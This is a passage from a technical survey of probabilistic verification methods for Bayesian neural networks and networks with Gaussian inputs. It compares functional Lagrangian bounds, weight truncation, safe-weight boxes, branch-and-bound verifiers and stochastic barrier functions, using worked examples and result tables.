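E[c(yₙ)] ≤ E[λ₁(y₁)] + the sum over k < n of max_y {E[λₖ₊₁(yₖ₊₁) | yₖ = y] − λₖ(y)} + max_y {c(y) − λₙ(y)}.

Each maximum involves only one layer's weights. To cover a set of inputs, one also maximizes the first term over that set.

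Berrada and colleagues derive this inequality using Lagrangian duality, a standard way to bound an optimization problem by replacing each constraint with a penalty. A multiplier sets the size of each penalty. Here the constraints require each layer's distribution to follow from the previous layer's. Each possible value y has its own constraint, so the multipliers for a layer form a function of y.

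By their Theorem 1, any choice of functions gives a valid upper bound, and the bound is exact when λₙ = c and each earlier λₖ(y) is the average of λₖ₊₁ given yₖ = y. BNN-DP uses this same recursion for its value functions. With these multipliers, every maximum is zero and the first term is the prediction. Computing them exactly is as hard as the original problem, so in practice one searches a simple family of functions by gradient descent. The maximizations can be approximate during the search, but the final ones must be exact or replaced by upper bounds.

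FL and BNN-DP are derived differently, but both pass upper bounds back through the network. In FL, adding the maxima from stage k onward to the multiplier λₖ gives an upper bound on the corresponding value function. If the multipliers are linear, each of these bounds is a single affine function.

### Why linear multipliers need limits

Berrada and colleagues assume that every layer's values lie in a known box, so that the maxima are finite. They acknowledge that a Gaussian posterior violates this assumption. The inequality above holds without this assumption, as long as the averages exist.

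Suppose one ReLU neuron's pre-activation y is a standard Gaussian truncated to [−R, R]. Since y has mean zero, a linear multiplier θy contributes nothing to the first term, and the bound is the maximum of ReLU(y) − θy. That maximum is the larger of θR, at y = −R, and (1 − θ)R, at y = R, so the best choice is θ = ½, which gives R/2. The true average of ReLU(y) is about 0.40, while the bound is 1.5 for R = 3 and 2.5 for R = 5. The bound grows without limit as R increases, for the same reason that the triangle relaxation has no upper line on the whole real line.

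A quadratic multiplier doesn't need the limits. For every real y,

ReLU(y) ≤ y/2 + y²/4 + 1/4,

because the difference between the two sides is (|y| − 1)²/4. Averaging over an untruncated standard Gaussian gives an upper bound of 0.5. Berrada and colleagues derive the averages of quadratic and exponential multipliers under Gaussian weights in an appendix, but they use linear multipliers in their experiments on Bayesian networks.

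Linear multipliers make each maximization easy. If yₖ is the vector of pre-activations and λₖ₊₁(y) = θₖ₊₁·y, the average over the next layer's weights depends on those weights only through their means. The maximization then splits into one small problem per neuron, and for ReLU each problem requires checking only the lower limit, zero and the upper limit. The weights' variances affect the result only through those limits.

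The limits therefore matter, and truncating each weight separately makes them very wide. A neuron with 128 inputs, all equal to 1, and independent weights with standard deviation σ has a pre-activation with standard deviation 11.3σ. If all the weights are 3σ from their means in the same direction, the pre-activation is 384σ from its mean, or 34 of its own standard deviations. BNN-DP chooses its box for the pre-activations directly, so for a layer of 64 neurons the box only has to extend 4.32 of these standard deviations on each side.

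The effect appears even in the earlier regression example, which has two hidden layers of one neuron each. The table gives upper bounds on the network's mean output at x = 1. The limits for FL come from interval arithmetic.

| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.251 |
| One affine bound on the hidden activation, no truncation | 0.290 |
| Linear multipliers, weights within 3 standard deviations | 0.458 |
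| Linear multipliers, weights within 5 standard deviations | 0.700 |

FL gives the looser bound here even though it covers less of the distribution. The affine bound in the second row averages the ReLU exactly and needs to hold only for activations, which are never negative. Defining FL's linear multipliers on activations too would make their maxima finite without truncation, but each maximization would then involve all of a layer's neurons at once.

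### What the functional Lagrangian achieved

Berrada and colleagues tested FL on Bayesian neural networks that classify MNIST images of handwritten digits. The networks came from earlier work by Wicker and colleagues, and Berrada and colleagues truncated each Gaussian weight at three standard deviations. For the first 500 test images, they tried to prove that the predicted class stays correct when every pixel can change by up to ε. The baseline, linear bound propagation, carries affine bounds forward through the layers for all permitted inputs and weights. The last column gives the share of images on which an attack failed to change the answer, which is an upper bound on the share any sound method could certify.

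| Hidden layers | Neurons | ε | Bound propagation | FL | Ceiling from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.025 | 66.2% | 76.4% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% | 74.8% |

FL closed more than half of the gap to the ceiling in every case except the last. It took about 530 seconds in total, compared with 17 for the baseline. Its results also depended heavily on its starting limits. When these were computed by interval arithmetic instead, the certified share for the network with one layer of 512 neurons fell from 74.6% to 57.0%.

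These networks have very narrow posteriors. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) reports standard deviations of about 10⁻⁵. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1, truncated weights can then move a first-layer pre-activation by at most about 0.024. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how well FL works under substantial weight uncertainty.

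In a second experiment, Berrada and colleagues tested networks on images unlike the training data, for which a network should report low confidence. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network is more confident about a random familiar image than about a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. They certified a lower limit on the AUC when an adversary can alter the unfamiliar images slightly. For their largest convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested against CIFAR-100, this limit rose from 0% to 29.5%. An actual attack reduced the AUC only to 67.4%.

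This network used dropout, so its support is bounded without truncation and the guarantee covers the whole distribution. But 29.5% is worse than guessing, so although the certificate improves on the baseline's, it doesn't show that the detector is useful under attack. For a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, with weights again truncated at three standard deviations, the certified AUC rose from 55.4% to 65.0% at the smallest perturbation.

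In a third experiment, the weights were fixed and noise was added to the input. The first layer's multiplier was the sum of a linear function and the exponential of another linear function. A linear multiplier depends only on the mean of the noise, whereas the exponential term also captures the partial cancellation of independent noise across pixels. On a convolutional network with 9,972 neurons, the certified AUC was 5.4% for bound propagation, 5.6% for linear multipliers and 23.2% with the exponential term.

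In that experiment, the noise had to lie within ±0.04 and satisfy a limit on its tails with parameter 0.1. By Hoeffding's lemma, any zero-mean noise within ±0.04 already satisfies the tail limit with parameter 0.04, so the limit adds only the requirement of a zero mean. A smaller parameter would have been valid and given a tighter bound. The printed formula for the average of the exponential term also omits the contribution of the input's mean, so it can be too low when that contribution is positive.

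The exponential term is less suited to Gaussian weights. The average of e^(γwz) over a Gaussian weight w grows like the exponential of z², which eventually exceeds the exponential of any linear function, so a multiplier of the same form in the previous layer couldn't match its growth on an unbounded set.

### How much probability truncation removes

A Gaussian weight falls within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973. The probability that n independent weights all do so is 0.9973ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. Adams and colleagues point out that for a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, FL with this cut-off covers only 0.1% of the posterior. This matches the formula, since such a network with two inputs and one output has 2,545 weights and biases, and 0.9973²⁵⁴⁵ is about 0.001.

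The next table compares a network of about that size with the MNIST classifier that has one layer of 512 neurons.

| Cut-off in standard deviations | Discarded per weight | Kept, 2,550 weights | Kept, 407,050 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.1% | about 10⁻⁴⁷⁸ |
| 4 | 0.000063 | 85% | about 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.85% | 79% |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.9995% | 99.92% |

Three standard deviations is therefore a poor cut-off for all but the smallest networks. Moving it to five or six recovers nearly all the probability but loosens the bounds. For the single neuron above, the bound R/2 grows by two thirds when R goes from 3 to 5, and in the two-layer example the upper bound rose from 0.458 to 0.700.

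Truncation is also less drastic than the tiny percentages in the first row make it look. With 2,550 weights, a typical draw has about seven weights beyond three standard deviations, most of them only just beyond. Such a network usually behaves much like one with no weights beyond the cut-off. If we treat the truncated posterior as its own model, each weight keeps its mean and loses 2.7% of its variance. The average activation of a ReLU neuron with one standard Gaussian weight, input 1 and no bias falls from 0.399 to 0.396.

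The guarantee would be exact if one deployed the truncated model, rejecting any weight drawn outside the limits. It may not hold for the original model, even if the two models are similar. For example, suppose a hidden neuron computes ReLU(w − 3), where w is a standard Gaussian weight, and the output is 10,000 times the neuron's activation. With w truncated at three standard deviations, the output is always zero and a verifier could certify the range [0, 0], but the original model's mean output is 3.8.

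### Putting the discarded part back

When the output is bounded, one can extend a bound to the whole distribution by treating the discarded draws like BNN-DP's outer cell, where softmax scores lie between 0 and 1. If p is the probability kept and a class's average score over the kept draws lies between L and U, the full average lies between

p·L and p·U + (1 − p).

At p = 0.9985, the correction widens the range by at most 0.0015. At p = 0.001, the range runs from at most 0.001 to at least 0.999, which is too wide to be useful.

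By the threshold from BNN-DP's shortcut, one class stays ahead of another on average over all draws if its average lead over the kept draws exceeds (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that a draw is kept. For the MNIST classifier with 407,050 weights, a cut-off at five standard deviations requires a lead of 0.26, and one at six requires 0.0008. At three, no lead is large enough, since a lead can't exceed 1. The certificates in the MNIST table can't be repaired without recomputing the bounds at a wider cut-off.

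Regression outputs have no such limits, so this repair doesn't work for them. In the example with ReLU(w − 3), truncation discards 0.27% of the draws. Increasing the factor of 10,000 can make the mean as large as we like without changing that percentage.

Some further information about the size of the output is needed. For instance, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the discarded draws contribute at most √(1 − p) times the output's root-mean-square value. For p = 0.9985 that is up to 4% of the root-mean-square value, a much larger correction than the 0.15% for softmax scores. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound also requires a separate bound on the mean square over the full distribution, so the method has to deal with the unbounded part again, as BNN-DP does with its outer cell.

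### Boxes of safe weights

Another group of methods also works with bounded sets of weights but counts everything outside them as a possible failure. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define probabilistic safety as

P_safe = the probability, over draws of w, that f^w(x) lies in S for every x in T,

where S is a set of acceptable outputs. To bound it from below, they repeat the following steps:

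1. They draw a set of weights from the posterior and put a box around it.
2. They propagate the input set T and the box of weights through the network together, using interval or affine bounds.
3. If every possible output lies in S, they keep the box.

After removing overlaps, they add up the probabilities of the boxes they kept, computing them as BNN-DP does for its cells. The sum is a sound lower bound under the full Gaussian posterior, because weights outside the boxes contribute nothing to it. The restriction to bounded supports that Adams and colleagues attribute to this method applies to FL, not to this calculation.

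The difficulty is the number of weights. With 407,050 weights, a single box must extend 5.3 standard deviations in every direction to hold 95% of the probability, and the verifier has to prove that every network in it is safe. Adding more boxes helps little because, as Batten and colleagues note, the number of fixed-size boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

They instead let each box grow. Their first algorithm starts from a small box around the sampled weights and enlarges it step by step until verification fails. The second also uses the gradient of the safety margin with respect to the weights to extend the box further in directions that don't reduce the margin. Their paper illustrates the benefit with a small network, ReLU(w₂·ReLU(w₁·x)), whose two weights are independent standard Gaussians. The network is safe if its output at x = 1 is at most 1. The box in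 which both weights lie between −1 and 1 is safe and holds 47% of the probability. Lowering a weight never raises the output, so the box can extend downward without limit in both weights. The enlarged box holds 71%, and the true probability of safety is about 95%.

Batten and colleagues compared the three approaches on real networks, using the same number of verification calls for each. The table gives the average certified probability of safety for some of these networks. In the first column, 2×256 means two hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

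| Network | ε | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1×128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, 1×512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2×256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST, 2×512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| MNIST, 2×1024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The abstract describes the new bounds as up to 40% tighter. The largest gain in the reported results is 32.4 percentage points, for the first network, where the bound more than doubles. Gains were small for most networks with two hidden layers, and no method certified anything for the largest of these. In the CIFAR-10 test, ε was zero, so the guarantee covers only the original image, and even then the best average was 35.6%.

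The figures for fixed boxes differ from those that Wicker and colleagues published, because Batten and colleagues found an error in the original code. For each weight, the code added up the probabilities of its intervals across all the boxes, then multiplied these sums over the weights. Suppose there are two standard Gaussian weights and two safe boxes, one with both weights in [0, 1] and the other with both in [1, 2]. The boxes' total probability is 0.135, but the code would give 0.228, because it also counts the two combinations with one weight in each interval, which nobody has verified. The error makes the published probabilities too high, although the underlying theory is correct. FL's results don't rely on that part of the code.

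### The probability of safety and the mean prediction

A good value of P_safe doesn't guarantee a good value of the mean prediction E[h(f^w(x))], or vice versa. In the two-weight network above, the mean output at x = 1 is 0.16, well below the limit of 1, but about 5% of sampled networks exceed that limit. In the example with ReLU(w − 3), 99.87% of sampled networks output exactly zero, but the mean is 3.8.

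The same can happen in classification. Suppose 60% of sampled networks give class A a score of 0.51, and 40% give class B a score of 0.99. Most networks predict A, but the average scores are 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B, so the Bayesian network predicts B.

P_safe counts a sampled network as safe only if it is safe on all of T. If half the networks fail at one input and the other half fail at another, P_safe is zero even though, at each input, at least half the networks are safe. Wicker and colleagues show that P_safe never exceeds the smallest probability of safety at a single input.

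The paper also states that if S requires output i to exceed a positive number a, the mean of that output is at least a·P_safe. This holds when the output can't be negative, as with softmax scores, but not in general. For example, suppose a = 1 and the output equals 1.1 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise. The inequality then gives a mean of at least 0.9, but the actual mean is about −9.

Boxes of weights can bound the mean directly if they cover the whole weight space. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) computes the smallest and largest output on each box over all x in T, then averages them, weighted by the boxes' probabilities. On an unbounded region outside the boxes, these extremes are 0 and 1 for softmax scores but generally infinite for a regression output, so the method doesn't give a finite range for regression.

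Wicker and colleagues studied a Bayesian network on a two-class set of traffic signs. They certified that its average score for the correct class would stay at or above 0.81 when the pixels of a speed-limit sign changed by up to 2/255. For a nonsense sign, they certified that neither class's average score could reach 0.75, so the network's prediction would remain uncertain. Their method, combined with training designed to make networks robust, produced certificates for convolutional networks with 471,000 parameters.

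Lechner and colleagues (2021) use safe sets of weights to change the model instead of only measuring its safety. According to Wicker and colleagues, Lechner's team studies Bayesian neural networks that control a system over an unlimited time, and alters the posterior so that only safe weights have any probability. Truncation is then part of the design, so the guarantee applies to the model actually in use. Batten and colleagues add that the method works only for small networks and relies on mixed-integer programming, an exact but computationally demanding form of optimization.

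Some newer posteriors lose less probability to truncation because they have fewer random entries. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each weight matrix as a product ABᵀ of two thin matrices with independent Gaussian entries. Their aim is to save parameters and capture correlations between weights, not verification. A 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 weights, but at rank 15 its two factors have only 15,360 entries. Truncating every factor entry at five standard deviations keeps 99.1% of the probability, compared with 86% for independent weights.

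Without truncation, the support is still unbounded. Multiplying by ABᵀ is equivalent to applying two Gaussian layers with no activation function between them, so the 15 values between the two layers can be arbitrarily large in either direction. As with leaky ReLU, the next layer's average activation then generally has no affine upper bound, so a backward recursion through this layer would need several affine pieces or a truncation.

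## How do methods for fixed networks cope with unbounded random inputs?

When the weights are fixed and the input is Gaussian, methods usually aim to bound a probability, such as the chance that the output stays within safe limits. This makes the tails easy to handle, as with softmax scores, because a verifier can skip an improbable region and add its probability to the uncertainty instead of finding an affine bound there.

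### Splitting the input space

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, bound the probability that g(x) ≥ 0, where g combines the network with the requirement on its output. Their algorithm, PV, accepts inputs that are unbounded in any number of directions. It starts with the trivial bounds 0 and 1 and treats the whole input space as one cell. Then it repeats four steps:

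1. It picks the cells with the largest probability.
2. It computes lower and upper limits for g on each of them, using the same tools as ordinary verification.
3. If g is nonnegative throughout a cell, it adds the cell's probability to the lower bound. If g is negative throughout, it subtracts the cell's probability from the upper bound.
4. It splits the cells that remain undecided.

PV cuts a bounded side in half. If a side is unbounded in both directions, PV splits it at 0. If a side runs from a to infinity, PV splits it at 2a or at 1, whichever is larger, so the successive split points are 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

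For example, let g(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x), where x is a standard Gaussian variable. The condition g(x) ≥ 0 holds when x ≤ 1.2, which has probability 0.885. PV first splits at 0. Interval arithmetic shows that g equals 1.2 below zero, so PV accepts that unbounded cell. Splits at 1 and 2 then decide [0, 1] and [2, ∞), which leaves only [1, 2] undecided and bounds the probability between 0.841 and 0.977. Three more splits, at 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, narrow the bounds to 0.870 and 0.894. PV could decide both unbounded cells in this example. When it can't decide one, it keeps moving the split outward until the probability of the remaining unbounded cell is negligible.

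Because the split points double, a few splits cover most of the probability even for distributions with heavy tails. To leave less than 0.001 of the probability beyond the last split point on one side, a standard Gaussian needs splits up to 4. A standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, needs splits up to 512, which is only seven more splits on that side.

Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is complete, meaning that it eventually reaches a verdict, under these assumptions:

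- Continuous inputs have a probability density.
- The network is Lipschitz continuous, so its output can't change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in its input.
- The event g(x) = 0 has probability zero. ReLU networks can violate this because their output can be exactly zero on a whole region, but a slight change in the threshold restores it.
- The final requirement on the probabilities doesn't hold with exact equality.

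The proof doesn't assume bounded inputs or finite moments. On bounded cells, the limits for g must converge as the cells shrink. On unbounded cells, only the probability has to shrink, which it does for any distribution as the cells move outward. The proof doesn't cover the rule PV used in the experiments to choose which input to split, but it covers a variant that performed about as well.

PV must also compute the probability of a box. For a Gaussian with correlated coordinates, Boetius and colleagues write the input as Ax + μ, where x has independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and treat this map as an extra first layer of the network. The probability of a box in x is then a product of one-variable probabilities. Their implementation doesn't account for rounding errors, so its guarantee assumes exact arithmetic.

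Splitting first at zero becomes a problem when there are many inputs. Any cell bounded in every direction lies on one side of zero in each coordinate, so with n independent standard Gaussian inputs it holds at most 2⁻ⁿ of the probability, or about one millionth for n = 20. Unless PV can decide unbounded cells directly, it needs an enormous number of bounded ones. Starting with a central box, as BNN-DP does, would avoid this.

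The tests on unbounded inputs came from FairSquare, an earlier fairness verifier, and had only two or three inputs and one or two hidden neurons. The task was to decide whether a network's rate of favorable decisions for one sex was high enough relative to the other, with every input except sex unbounded. PV solved four more of these problems than FairSquare within 15 minutes. On the problems both solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

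Larger tests used bounded or discrete inputs. For one ACAS Xu network with uniformly distributed inputs, PV bounded the share of inputs that violate a safety property between 0.17% and 2.92% after 10 seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An exact method took almost nine hours to find the true value, 1.43%. On fairness problems based on census data, PV solved each problem with up to seven inputs in less than half an hour but exceeded its one-hour limit with eight. Increasing the network to 10,000 neurons had little effect on the running time, although Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

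### Splitting on the signs of neurons

BaB-prob, the method of Wang and Tsiotras, splits on whether a neuron's pre-activation is negative, so that neuron's ReLU is exactly affine within each branch. It is intended for networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, where splitting the input space is impractical.

The goal is to decide whether f(X) > 0 with at least a given probability, such as 0.95. Suppose that a·x + b never exceeds f(x) on the relevant set. Then f is positive whenever a·x + b is, so the probability that a·X + b > 0 is a lower bound. If X is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, this probability is

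Φ((a·μ + b)/√(aᵀΣa)).

An affine function above f gives an upper bound in the same way. The probability for each branch must also include the sign conditions that define the branch. For the lower bound, BaB-prob requires the affine lower bound on a pre-activation to be nonnegative when the neuron is on, and the affine upper bound to be negative when the neuron is off. For the upper bound, it swaps the two affine bounds. Summing the bounds over all branches gives bounds on the whole probability.

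The earlier example, f(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x), shows what splitting gains. If x is limited to [−R, R], the triangle relaxation's upper line for ReLU is (x + R)/2, so the lower line for f is positive only when x < 2.4 − R. With 0 as the lower line for ReLU, the upper line for f is 1.2, which is always positive, so the upper bound on the probability is 1.

| Limit R | Lower bound before splitting | Bound after splitting at x = 0 |
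|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.885 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.885 |
| 10 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.885 |

After the split, the two branches contribute 0.500 and 0.385, which add up to the true probability. Wide limits therefore make the starting bounds useless but don't affect the final result.

The completeness proof uses the same fact. A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so splitting eventually makes every ReLU affine on every branch, and the lower and upper bounds then coincide. The proof requires the exact probability of each set defined by linear inequalities, but not a density. The number of branches can reach 2^n for a network with n neurons.

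BaB-prob needs a bounded input, so Wang and Tsiotras truncated Gaussian noise to a ball that contains 99.7% of it. They don't account for the remaining 0.3%, but the correction for truncated weights with bounded outputs works here too. To certify a threshold of 0.95 for the full Gaussian, the probability under the truncated noise must be at least 0.953, so omitting the correction matters only for networks very close to the threshold.

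The table gives the share of problems that each method settled within two minutes. PROVEN is an earlier method that converts affine bounds into probabilities without splitting. One version of BaB-prob splits the neurons in order, starting with the first layer. The other also estimates how much each split would improve the bounds.

| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, in order | BaB-prob, by estimated gain |
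|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 784 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 56.7% | 20.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 64 channels | 784 | 36.7% | 0% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 81.7% |

PV did best on the two sets with the fewest inputs, and BaB-prob did best on the others. PV's splitting rules and fairness tests show that it doesn't require bounded inputs, but Wang and Tsiotras describe it as requiring them, so they gave it truncated noise too.

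The noise on the MNIST images was very small. A ball of radius 0.02 contained 99.7% of its probability, which for 784 independent pixels means a standard deviation of about 0.0007 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than a fifth of one step on the usual 256-level gray scale.

The reported verdicts are also statistical, although the method is sound in theory. Wang and Tsiotras estimated each branch's probabilities from 100,000 random samples because exact computation is slow in high dimensions. They report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the verdicts. That confidence is approximate because the calculation uses estimated variances and doesn't correct for repeatedly checking the result and stopping once it passes.

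PT-LiRPA (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) also uses samples, but at an earlier stage, to estimate the limits of hidden neurons. These limits are tighter than computed ones and so give tighter affine bounds, but the bounds are sound only with a stated probability. With a Gaussian input, some possible values always fall outside the sampled limits. After n independent draws of a continuous quantity, the next draw exceeds the largest so far with probability 1/(n + 1), or about one in 10,000 for n = 10,000.

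### Enclosing the network between two ReLU networks

PV and BaB-prob bound the probability of one event at a time. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, bound the entire cumulative distribution function F(y), the probability that the output is at most y. Their method requires a compact input domain. The main theorems all assume that the input density is bounded and piecewise continuous on a box with finite sides.

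The calculation starts from ReLU networks, which divide the input box into finitely many polytopes and are affine on each. If the density is a polynomial on each of finitely many pieces, F(y) is a sum of integrals of polynomials over polytopes, which have exact formulas. For other activation functions, such as tanh, Kofnov and colleagues build a ReLU network that is never below the original and another that is never above it:

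1. They compute limits for every neuron by interval arithmetic.
2. They divide each neuron's range into segments on which the activation function is either convex or concave.
3. They bound each segment with chords on one side and tangents on the other, as in the usual relaxations of sigmoidal functions.
4. They combine these bounds from layer to layer according to the signs of the weights.

Call the resulting networks U and L, with L ≤ f ≤ U. If U(x) ≤ y, then f(x) ≤ y, so

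P(U(X) ≤ y) ≤ F(y) ≤ P(L(X) ≤ y).

If the density isn't a piecewise polynomial, they also replace it with a smaller one on the left and a larger one on the right.

The gap between the bounds depends on the distribution as well as the network. If U and L are each within ε of f, the two probabilities lie between F(y − ε) and F(y + ε). The more steeply F rises near y, the wider this range is. If the output takes the value y with positive probability, the range doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, which is why the convergence theorem covers only points where F is continuous.

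Two parts of this method would fail on an unbounded domain. Without limits on the neurons, the range in the second step is infinite. And a polynomial can't serve as an upper bound on a Gaussian density over an infinite interval, because any polynomial that stays positive there has an infinite integral. But the method can still give bounds for a Gaussian input if one corrects for the missing probability as for BaB-prob.

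In the experiments, one to three inputs were random, with Gaussian or Gaussian-mixture distributions. The theorems apply only after these distributions are truncated to a box. On a diabetes data set with noise in one input, the upper and lower bounds on F were 0.013 apart on average. On the iris and wine data sets, the average gap ranged from less than 0.0001 to 0.076. The gap varied a lot between cases, and its standard deviation was often larger than its mean.

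Kofnov and colleagues also counted how often other estimates fell outside their bounds. On the diabetes data, an estimate from 100 million random samples fell outside at 7 of 20 points on average. The standard error of such an estimate is at most 0.00005, so sampling error alone could put it outside the bounds only where the true value is very close to one of them. The estimate could also fall outside if the tails were treated differently, for example if the samples came from a full Gaussian and the bounds from a truncated one. The count is therefore a poor measure of how tight the bounds are overall.

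### Working with frequencies instead of values

Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, avoid truncating the input. They represent each random value X by its characteristic function,

φ(t) = E[e^(itX)], where i is the square root of −1.

This function exists for every distribution, including those without a mean, and it determines the distribution completely. The method passes it through the network. Multiplying X by a weight w turns φ(t) into φ(wt), adding a bias b multiplies it by e^(itb), and adding independent values multiplies their characteristic functions. For a ReLU, the new characteristic function is

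½[1 + φ(t)] + (i/2)[H(t) − H(0)],

where H is the Hilbert transform of φ, an integral of φ(s)/(π(t − s)) over all frequencies s. A similar formula recovers the probability that the output is below a given value.

The result is an approximation and doesn't bound the true probability from either side. One reason is that a computer can evaluate φ only at finitely many frequencies between two cutoffs, so the method limits the range of frequencies instead of the range of values. Pilipovsky and colleagues choose the cutoffs by assuming that φ shrinks toward zero, but after a ReLU it tends to the probability that the neuron is off. They observe that the numerical method performs poorly at the jump the ReLU creates in the distribution, and that the errors carry over to later layers.

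The other reason is that the method multiplies the characteristic functions of neurons in the same layer, which is correct only if those neurons are independent. Neurons that share an input usually aren't. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, for a standard Gaussian x. The output is zero with probability zero, but each neuron outputs zero half the time, so treating them as independent gives a 25% probability that the output is zero. A finer frequency grid wouldn't correct this error.

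The reported errors are consistent with some error remaining however fine the grid is. In the 2022 preprint of *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, Pilipovsky and colleagues tested 1,000 random networks with two Cauchy inputs and ten hidden neurons against estimates from 10,000 samples. The average error in the probability was 0.10 on a coarse grid, which took 0.03 seconds, and 0.021 at the best setting, which took 19 seconds. With a finer step in the Hilbert transform, the average error was still 0.023. In one trial, the method estimated a probability of 23.6%, compared with 27.9% from sampling.

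In the same example, the output exceeds −17.4 with probability 95%, and the characteristic-function method put this threshold at −22.7. A method that derives a guaranteed threshold from only 501 samples gave much looser results, −75 in the best of 500 runs and about −3,300 on average, because a few extreme draws from the heavy tails determined its answer.

### Expected values in stochastic control

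In control, the random input is often noise that disturbs a system at every step, and the quantity to bound is an average again. Suppose that the next state is f(x) + v, where x is the current state and v is Gaussian noise. A stochastic barrier function B certifies that the system is unlikely to reach an unsafe set. It is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe set and at most γ at the starting states, and satisfies

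E[B(f(x) + v)] ≤ B(x) + β for every safe state x.

The probability of reaching the unsafe set within N steps is then at most γ + βN. The condition averages over all values of v, so checking it is difficult for the same reason as bounding a value function in BNN-DP.

Polynomial barriers avoid the difficulty because the Gaussian average of a polynomial has an exact formula. If B(x) = x² and the noise has standard deviation σ, the average of B at the next state is f(x)² + σ². *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz et al., 2022) uses polynomial barriers for systems in which f is a neural network, and encloses f between piecewise-affine functions. Because the barrier is a polynomial, the pieces have to divide only the states, and the noise needs no cutoff.

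*Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) makes B itself a neural network and checks the conditions with affine bounds and branch and bound. If B has one hidden ReLU layer, its average over the noise also has an exact formula. A hidden neuron with weights w and bias b has mean activation g(m, r), the function from BNN-DP, with m = w·f(x) + b and r = √(wᵀΣw), where Σ is the covariance of the noise. The formula is simpler than with Gaussian weights because r doesn't depend on x.

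A deeper barrier network has no such formula, but one can split the noise into a central box and an outer region and bound the average as BNN-DP does for softmax scores. Replacing B with min(B, 1) keeps the function from growing without limit in the outer region, so noise there adds at most its probability to β. The new function still satisfies all the conditions, because the average of min(B, 1) is never more than the smaller of 1 and the average of B. It needs only one extra neuron, since min(B, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − B).

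The probability that the noise falls outside the box is added to the bound once for every step, so the box must be larger than for a single prediction. For example, if the noise has two independent coordinates and the system runs for 100 steps, a box that extends three standard deviations in each direction misses 0.54% of the noise at each step. This adds 0.54 to the final bound and makes it nearly useless. A box that extends five standard deviations adds only about 0.0001.

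Other certificates must decrease on average by a fixed amount at each step, for example to prove that a system eventually reaches a target. Capping such a function at 1 would fail wherever it is above the cap, because it would be constant there. If the function V changes by at most L times the distance between two states, one can use

V(f(x) + v) ≤ V(f(x)) + L‖v‖

outside the box. This bound is affine in the length of the noise, and its contribution is small because large noise is rare. For one-dimensional noise and a cutoff at four standard deviations, the second term adds less than 0.0003 times L times the standard deviation.

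In *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2024), Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues also study barriers that are constant on each cell of a partition. The average is then the sum, over all cells, of each cell's value times the probability of moving there, much like BNN-DP's bounds on softmax scores.

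## How is tightness measured, and how tight have the bounds proved to be?

Published tests measure tightness by the width of the output range for regression and by the certified radius for classification. Both measures depend on the network's behavior as well as on how loose the bounds are. In these tests, BNN-DP gives far narrower ranges than FL for regression and larger radii for most fully connected classifiers, but smaller radii for convolutional networks. Its ranges are narrow for regression networks with one hidden layer but can be very wide for those with three.

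### Measures of tightness

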